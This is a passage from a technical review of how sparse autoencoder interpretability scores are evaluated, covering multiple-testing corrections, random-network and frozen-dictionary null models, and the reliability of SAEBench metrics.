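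Choosing the best results can even make a dictionary with no meaningful latents look good. Suppose a judge answers ten intruder questions about each of 10,000 meaningless latents, and guesses every time. The chance of getting at least five of the ten right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.033$$

So about 330 latents would reach 50%, and about nine would reach 70%. A paper could show only those nine in a table, and every number in it would be correct.

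Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. In a well-known 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some places in its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers used a standard analysis that tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduced the effect in a BERT model with random weights, where some activations seemed to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews until the analysis was corrected for the number of correlations tested.

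Searches for the feature behind a behaviour carry the same risk. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for SAE latents that predict when GPT-2 fails at a simple language task. The top-ranked latent seemed to stand for cryptographic keys. It did not rank first with any of four other random seeds, and the five runs produced four different top-ranked latents.

### Separating the choice from the test

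The simplest remedy for cherry-picking is to draw features at random. If 60 of 100 random latents pass a test, the share in the whole dictionary is about 60%, give or take ten points. Random sampling takes no more work than testing 100 hand-picked latents, but it will usually miss the rare latents that a researcher cares about most. Delisle and Tan therefore scored two groups: 100 random latents and the 100 whose removal most damaged the model's predictions.

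A researcher who wants to pick out the best latents can test them again on new examples. If the judge answers ten new intruder questions about each of the 330 lucky latents, about 11 will pass a second time. The second round needs 3,300 questions, compared with 100,000 in the first, because it covers only the latents that passed the first.

Several 2026 papers keep the data for choosing and testing apart:

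- Delisle and Tan used separate articles for writing explanations and testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.
- Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755.
- *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided its text three ways, with 60% for training the SAE, 20% for interpreting its latents and 20% for testing them.

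This leaves less data for each step, which matters most for rare latents. A latent that activates on one token in 100,000 would have only about five examples in a set of 500,000 tokens.

New examples from the same collection would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, however, because the pattern about songs would probably have held for other Quora questions. Exposing it requires a different collection, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same SAE latents on four collections: the Pile and C4 (both general text), Wikipedia, and computer code. In one of the models they studied, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the collections. But the ten latents with the highest simulation scores on the Pile and the ten with the highest on C4 overlapped less than two random lists would.

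This is harder to interpret than the BERT result. A latent for legal language should score differently on law reports and on computer code, so a change in score between collections is not always an error. Differences in content are a less convincing explanation when both collections are general text. The top ten also changed when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, so much of the disagreement is probably noise. Using more collections also leaves fewer latents to compare, since 258 of the sampled latents had at least one activating example on the Pile but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

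### Correcting for the number of tests

A researcher can also make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below, say, 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass.

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 latents are meaningless, and the judge is right 80% of the time on the other 2,000. With ten questions per latent, the two corrections lead to very different pass marks:

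| Rule | Correct answers needed | Meaningless latents that pass | Good latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, half right | 5 of 10 | about 262 | about 1,987 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 6 of 10 | about 51 | about 1,934 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 9 of 10 | almost certainly none | about 752 |

The Bonferroni correction removes the false positives but also more than 60% of the good latents. It makes sense when even one false positive would be a serious problem, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually better for building a catalogue of features. Asking more questions per latent reduces both false positives and missed good latents. With 50 questions per latent, a guessing judge would get half of them right for only about two latents in a million, but the judging would cost five times as much.

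*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 24,576 GPT-2 latents for correlation with whether an answer is correct, using a Bonferroni correction. Without the correction, about 1,200 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. With it, 307 passed. The strongest correlation was 0.238, which explains about 6% of the variation, so a feature that passes the corrected test is not necessarily a good detector. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select latents for each of their tasks.

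*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) also controls the false discovery rate, by pairing each latent with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations to the other latents but no connection to the labels. A classifier receives both. A meaningless latent and its knockoff are equally likely to get the larger weight, so the number of knockoffs that outweigh their latents by a wide margin estimates how many meaningless latents outweigh their knockoffs by as much.

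Enkhbayar tested 512 latents for a relation to sentiment, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The method must estimate the correlations between all the latents tested, which requires more sentences than latents. Enkhbayar therefore tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, so rare ones could not be selected. The knockoffs also assume that activations follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes latents that are usually zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a latent can also fail such a test because the evidence is too weak.

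Mencattini et al. (2026) faced the same problem in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, where they used SAE latents to look for unknown effects of a treatment in a scientific trial. They searched recursively because testing each latent separately creates a multiple-testing problem, and because a single latent can mix several effects.

These corrections address only patterns that arise by chance. Most of the patterns in the BERT study were real properties of the sentences the annotators saw, so correcting for the number of tests would not have removed them.

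### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop once the results look convincing. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to pass the test. An anytime-valid test allows any number of checks.

Such a test works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a judge of intruder questions is doing better than guessing. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 2.5, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.625. If the judge is guessing, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call the current stake an e-value.

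After four correct answers in a row, the e-value is 39 and the researcher can stop. But the test requires more evidence in borderline cases. Five correct answers out of ten give an e-value of only 9.3, although they would be significant in an ordinary test with ten planned questions.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies this idea to testing whether a model needs a latent for a task. The evidence for each latent comes from ablations, which remove the latent's contribution and measure the effect. The paper then uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values to select the latents that pass. This procedure remains valid however the latents depend on each other, which is useful because SAE latents often activate together.

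The task was to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Of 89 candidate latents in GPT-2, six passed at a false discovery rate of 5%. To accept six out of 89 at this level, the procedure requires each to have an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05) ≈ 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Enkhbayar's knockoff method selected none from the same data.

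This strictness makes small effects easier to miss. In an artificial task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, but it found latents with large effects more readily than those with small ones, so the 83 rejected candidates may include some that matter a little. Every step also requires new runs of the model. Khera's test concerns whether latents are used, not whether they can be recognized, but the same statistics would work for intruder detection or any other test where the success rate from guessing is known.

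*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) introduces confidence intervals for experiments that change a model's internal activations. The intervals stay valid even if researchers check the results continuously. A version that adapts to how much the results vary reduced the resources needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

### Preregistration

A correction for multiple tests works only if someone knows how many tests were run. That number is often unknown, because a researcher who tried three datasets and two pass marks may report only the combination that worked. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers commit in writing to the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before anyone sees the results. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for interpretability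 research.

Preregistration is still rare in this field, but there is an example from a neighbouring area. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as carrying out a task. It preregistered 18,480 combinations of analysis choices for a single task in GPT-2. One of the seven methods for finding circuits did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. For 52.3% of these, the preregistered threshold rule accepted no circuit.

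The main drawback of preregistration is that a rule that sounded reasonable in advance can turn out to discard half the data. But without a preregistered plan, researchers could switch to a more convenient rule without readers knowing. Preregistration doesn't have to prevent exploration. A researcher can browse thousands of latents, write down what the interesting ones seem to mean, and preregister only the test of those meanings on new text.

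## Comparison with random networks and random dictionaries

Corrections for multiple testing compare a latent's score with what guessing would produce. But a latent can score better than guessing even if the network has learned nothing, because text itself contains patterns that a latent can follow and any judge would recognize. To measure how much of a score comes from training, researchers apply the same scoring to a null model, which is a deliberately meaningless version of the network or dictionary.

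Suppose latents from a trained network average 0.80 on a test where guessing gives 0.50. If latents from an untrained network average 0.55, training accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. If they average 0.79, the score is no evidence that the network learned anything, though the trained network's latents may still be meaningful.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

An influential early use of this idea was to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so there was no real connection between image and label to learn.

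Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Such maps can look convincing, but they can't help anyone find out what a particular network has learned. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. The result for another method, integrated gradients, depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomized, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive no longer matched the original.

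The result of a null test can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, so the test can't distinguish them.

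### Latents from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. The models they tested had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

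- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Step 0: the model with its initial weights, before any training.
- Re-randomized: every weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- Re-randomized except for the embeddings: the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- Noise control: the trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs.

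They trained separate SAEs on several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of web text. They then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain them. They scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge classifies marked tokens as fitting the explanation or not.

On the largest model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The pattern was much the same in a subset of experiments that trained the SAEs on more data, a billion tokens.

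If the judge had scored well by using the positions of the marks, as Chen's simple rules did, it would probably have scored well on the noise control too. It did not, so the random networks' latents must have had patterns that the judge could recognize.

If individual latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the averages of two samples of 100 latents has a margin of error of about 0.04. So the overlap is good evidence against a large advantage for trained networks on this score, but not against a slight one.

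### Why a random network has readable latents

A network with random weights still gives the same output for the same input. The word "trainers" enters as the same vector each time and, unless the layers mix in too much from the surrounding words, leaves as nearly the same vector. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector. The judge then sees several passages with "trainers" highlighted, which makes its task easy.

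Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose an input vector is a combination of a few features from a large set, **x** = *D***z** plus a little noise. The columns of *D* are the feature directions, and **z** is a list of strengths that are mostly near zero. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

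The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the list **z** is the same, so if the input was a sparse mixture of features, the output is too.

Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so the researchers tested small random networks on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. As expected, SAEs could describe this data more sparsely than they could describe Gaussian noise. But the difference was much smaller after both passed through a random network. Random networks may therefore add some sparsity to any input as well as preserve what is already there. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

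But added sparsity alone is unlikely to make latents readable. In the noise control, activations also pass through many layers, yet the judge found the latents hard to interpret. The random networks' latents are probably readable because each word has a consistent vector, which the control lacks.

### Separating simple latents from abstract ones

If this is right, random networks should mostly have latents for single words. Heap and colleagues tested this with entropy. For each latent, they took its strongest examples and calculated *p*<sub>t</sub>, the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is

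$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent has an entropy of 0 bits if it activates on only one token, 2 bits if its activation is spread evenly over four tokens, and 5 bits if it is spread evenly over 32.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. One latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activates on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, equipment for training medical staff, and sports shoes. Another, from a fully re-randomized version, activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer's description was nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something, although all the latent's top examples contain "Stark".

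Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because a latent that fires on random words also has high entropy, as the noise control consistently did. The two measures are more useful together. In the randomized models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained model had a clear group of latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning they activated on many different words and still fitted their explanations. An average score over all latents doesn't show this group.

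A latent with low entropy isn't always simple, either. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about finance has an entropy of 0, yet the network has to use the context to produce it. Such latents are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports over a hundred latents in one SAE, trained on a small language model, that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. They would all have low entropy, like the "trainers" latent. Matched intruders, described earlier, could separate these context-dependent latents from the simple ones.

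### Where trained networks score higher

Bricken and colleagues compared a trained and a random network two years before Heap and colleagues. Their language model had only one layer, and they made the random version by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. The SAE for the random version had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them.

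Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where automated scores distinguished the two networks well, but its detailed results are more mixed. A human annotator preferred the trained model's latents, but the automated score had a higher median for the random model. The random model had more single-token latents, which are easy to explain and predict. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's did about as badly as ordinary neurons.

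For example, suppose single-token latents score 0.8 in both networks, while other latents score 0.5 in the trained network and 0.1 in the random one.

| | Single-token latents | Other latents | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 30% | 70% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Random network | 70% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.8 |

The trained network does at least as well as the random network on each kind of latent, but their averages are equal and the random network has the higher median. Reporting the two kinds separately would show the difference.

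The human annotator's preference also needs careful interpretation, because some of the 14 points on the scale depended on whether a latent made sensible next words more likely. A random network's latents cannot do this, so they lost those points however clear their activations were. An automated version of the same check gave a median of 0.74 for the trained model's latents and 0.5, which is chance, for the random model's. The check measures how a latent affects the network's output, which SAE training does not use.

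Network size also seems to matter. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. They also mention earlier work on models of chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way most words are.

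The broadest comparison comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, who trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia 1B, before and after the model's own training. They used several of their benchmark's tests:

- Reconstruction: how little the model's predictions change when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. The trained model scored much higher.
- Sparse probing: how well a few latents predict a label, such as the topic of a text. The trained model scored much higher.
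- Spurious correlation removal: whether removing latents for one concept, such as gender, stops a classifier from using it to predict another, such as profession. The trained model scored much higher.
- Automated interpretability, measured by detection: the trained model scored only slightly higher.
- Targeted probe perturbation: whether removing the latents for one category affects only the classifier for that category. The random model scored higher.

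These results support Heap and colleagues on the score that both studies focus on, but they also show that other tests can distinguish trained from random networks. Some of the gaps between the two may have little to do with the SAEs. A classifier that used the activations directly, without an SAE, was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so the random model's activations held less information for its SAE to find. The 84% is high for an untrained network, presumably because the words alone reveal a lot about a text's topic.

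For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the random model's lead on the last test. That test measures how much a classifier's accuracy changes, and the random model's classifiers start with lower accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues designed the tests to compare different SAEs on one model, not to compare models.

### A dictionary test with known answers

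Random networks test whether a score depends on what the network learned. A separate question is whether it depends on what the SAE learned, which Korznikov and colleagues studied in two experiments. The first used the artificial activations described at the start, with about 20 of the 3,200 known directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network. To measure recovery, they found the most similar latent for each true direction:

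$$\mathrm{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for other solutions.

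A large dictionary doesn't need the true directions to reconstruct well, so the wrong ones can explain two thirds of the variance. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, which accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Choosing the closest direction to what remains, and repeating this 20 times, would explain roughly 90%. SAEs choose all their latents in one pass and do worse.

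The recovery rates given at the start, 43% for TopK and 7–9% for the others, come from a more realistic setting, in which the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The recovered features were nearly all common ones, so the low percentages understate how much of the usual activity the SAEs capture. The most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. This would be little help to a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as a sign of deception.

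The features in both settings occur independently, unlike those in real text. On *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Real activations have no known answers, so for the second experiment Korznikov and colleagues built null models from the SAE itself. They made three versions in which the encoder or the decoder was at least partly random:

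- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, while the encoder learns as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent starts with a random direction and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. The encoder again learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a random direction in the activations. Training sets only the threshold for activating and the decoder.

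They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The main results are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, which have about 74,000 latents, 160 of them active on average. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini explained 200 random latents from each SAE, then used the explanations to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. In the probing test, a classifier predicted a concept from the single best latent. The editing test transferred latents between words, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

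| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and no single baseline reaches all three. Picking the best of several baselines for each test favours the baselines, just as picking the best latents favours a dictionary.

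Across both models and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs of each kind. Their advantage grew when the classifier could use five latents instead of one. With five latents, the scores on layer 12 were 0.85 for the fully trained SAE, 0.80 for the frozen decoder and 0.72 for the soft-frozen one.

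The editing test seems to be informative only on layer 12. Its score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones, so a baseline that matches a trained SAE there has done little better than an edit that does nothing. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

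### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The case against the interpretability score, and most of the case against the editing score, depends on the soft-frozen decoder being close to random. To support this, Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 74,000 latents starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature direction is less than 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>. So almost certainly no latent can ever point exactly along the feature.

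But a latent doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful. Let **r** be a latent's random start and **u** any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The rule allows the latent to move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

This vector also has length one. Its cosine is 0.8 with **r**, as required, and 0.6 with **u**. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise the cosine with almost any feature to about 0.6. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37°, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as "vanishingly small".

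The sum of several latents can get closer to **u** than a single latent can. If four latents move towards **u** from different random starts, their random parts partly cancel in the sum, and its cosine with **u** is about 0.83. With ten latents, the cosine is about 0.92. Nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs combine latents this way, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

The paper's own tests with stricter limits help to show how much the learned part matters. The second column below is the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a direction perpendicular to its start. The last row is a frozen decoder whose random directions come from the same distribution as the soft-frozen starts. (The frozen decoder in the previous table did better on explained variance because its directions followed the overall spread of Gemma's activations.)

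| Required cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with a new direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that the soft-frozen decoder's editing and probing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But going from 0.95 to a completely frozen decoder lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12. Even a small learned part of each direction evidently improves the results a lot, so the soft-frozen decoder's success on these tests can't be credited to random directions.

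The decoder may be the wrong part to freeze when testing interpretability. The judge is given only the passages where a latent activates. The encoder determines those passages, and it was free to learn in both decoder baselines, so a latent could have a meaningful activation pattern even with a random decoder direction. The frozen encoder is the better null model for this score, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs averaged close to 0.9. That is still more than one would expect from meaningless latents, but random directions in a trained network do respond to real patterns, as they did in BERT.

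The null result is most convincing for probing. The completely frozen decoder came within a few points of the trained SAE on layer 12, and giving the decoder more freedom made no consistent difference. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains this, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. How well the single best latent matches a concept is therefore weak evidence about the other latents.

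The experiment shows that a dictionary can score almost as well as a fully trained one even when none of its directions can have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with most features, but it doesn't show that meaningless latents get high interpretability scores. A good score doesn't establish that a latent's direction is right, which matters to anyone who uses that direction to change a model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs in general.

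They also found that frozen versions of TopK SAEs stayed competitive on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on the artificial data was specific to that data. This doesn't follow, because if the standard scores can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features, a tie on those scores doesn't show that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data, repeating the runs with several random seeds, and reporting the gap for each test separately. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so adding the three frozen versions raises the time from half a day to about two days. But the procedure doesn't include a random network. All three frozen SAEs read activations from a trained model, so a score that depended only on recognizing single words could pass this check and still fail the one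 Heap and colleagues used.

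## Whether scores are repeatable and agree with known answers

Researchers often use interpretability scores to choose between two dictionaries that are both reasonably good. Suppose a new SAE design raises the average score from 0.83 to 0.85. This is progress only if the gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the test, and if higher scores mean better features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked both conditions for the tests in *SAEBench*, which most such comparisons use.

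### What SAEBench measures

Four of the tests that Chanin audited appeared in the previous section: automated interpretability, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The automated interpretability test applies detection to 1,000 random latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the test's score as the share of correct predictions.

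The fifth test, RAVEL, checks whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The sixth, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Running the same test again

Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE, which had 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Any change in the score was therefore noise. The interpretability score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

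If someone scores two SAEs once each, both scores contain this noise, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large. The usual multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, which raises it to 2.776. The smallest difference that counts is therefore

$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

An increase from 0.83 to 0.85 would exceed the threshold, but an increase to 0.84 would not. By the same reasoning, averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.006.

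The score is this precise because it averages over many latents. If individual latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.005. The individual scores can still be very noisy.

Some of the other tests are much less repeatable:

| Test | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, using five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
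| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, using one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For the last test, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score itself.

People may not notice a difference even if it is repeatable. Many significant differences in NPMI, for example, did not appear in human scores. The threshold also applies only to two particular SAEs. Training either design again with another seed would produce a different SAE, and a comparison of the two designs has to account for this.

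### Telling similar SAEs apart

To measure this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a design that contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The versions differed only in how many of these smaller dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each version with three seeds and scored nine snapshots of each run. This let Chanin divide the variation in each metric into differences between versions, between seeds, and between snapshots of the same run.

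Chanin counted a metric as having a clear signal if differences between versions made up at least 20% of the variation, because simulations with pure noise exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 times. Only seven of 34 metrics reached this threshold. Four of them measure basic properties such as reconstruction error, and the other three are RAVEL's "disentangle" score and two settings of sae-probes. For automated interpretability, versions accounted for 16% of the variation, seeds for 11% and snapshots for 72%.

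The 20% mark may make the automated interpretability score look worse than it is. The simulation treated all snapshots as independent, but snapshots from one run share a seed. With three seeds per version, differences between seeds alone should create differences between versions about a third as large. RAVEL's share for versions (25%) is 2.9 times what its share for seeds (26%) would produce this way, and a ratio that high would occur by chance about one time in ten. For automated interpretability the ratio is 4.4, which would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence that automated interpretability distinguishes these versions is therefore at least as strong as the evidence for RAVEL, which passed the 20% mark.

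The best-scoring version often changed with the seed. On nine of the 34 metrics, a different version scored best under each of the three seeds. On automated interpretability, the same version scored best under two seeds and another did under the third. Chanin notes that nine is no more than chance would give. If the winner under each seed were picked at random from the four versions, all three winners would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. Training each version only once would not reveal this disagreement.

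The metrics did better on four SAEs that differed more in both design and sparsity. Their rankings of these SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs. The interpretability scores of the four SAEs varied 1.8 times as much as one SAE's score varied between snapshots. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. Chanin says that when the ratio is 2 or less, picking a winner from one snapshot is roughly a coin flip. This seems too pessimistic, because if both kinds of variation are normally distributed, one snapshot would rank two SAEs correctly about 84% of the time at a ratio of 1.8.

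### A dictionary with known answers

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. One warning sign is a score that falls as an SAE trains. The scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, while the interpretability score rose.

A stronger check requires knowing the true features. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. Some features are much more common than others, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as a text can mention a spaniel only if it mentions a dog. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, measured how closely their latents matched the true directions, and then checked whether each SAEBench test ranked the SAEs in the same order as this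 measurement.

The sparse probing task was to predict whether a given feature, or a combination of features, was active. For features common enough for the SAEs to learn, scores correlated with true quality at 0.48 to 0.87. But the test became too easy, because nearly all the SAEs were over 99% accurate at predicting single features from 16 latents, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

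The other two tests did worse. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 when it removed 10 latents and −0.64 when it removed 500. Even with 10 latents removed, the test ranked an artificial SAE with perfect answers below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

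Chanin could not check the interpretability score this way. The artificial activations come from a random number generator rather than a model reading text, so a language model has no passages to describe.

There is some evidence that the score measures something real. When Chanin replaced a trained SAE's weights with random ones, keeping the number of active latents the same, the score fell from 0.790 to 0.694, far more than noise would explain. The score stayed at 0.790 when Chanin shuffled only the decoder, giving every latent the wrong direction, which confirms that the score doesn't depend on a latent's direction.

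Choosing between two trained SAEs is harder. An SAE with many latents for single words, which are easy to describe, could score higher than one whose latents match the network's own features more closely but are harder to put into words. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the true features of real language models are unknown.

### Different texts and different examples

Chanin's repeated runs used the same procedure and source of text, but published scores often come from different procedures and different texts. In their 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues varied five things, one at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanation, the wording of the explanation, and the SAE design. They tested two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores for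 Pythia.

| Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Text and examples together accounted for most of the variation in every score, and SAE design accounted for almost none. The results for Apertus were similar, except that SAE design accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores and wording accounted for 57% of the variation in fuzzing scores.

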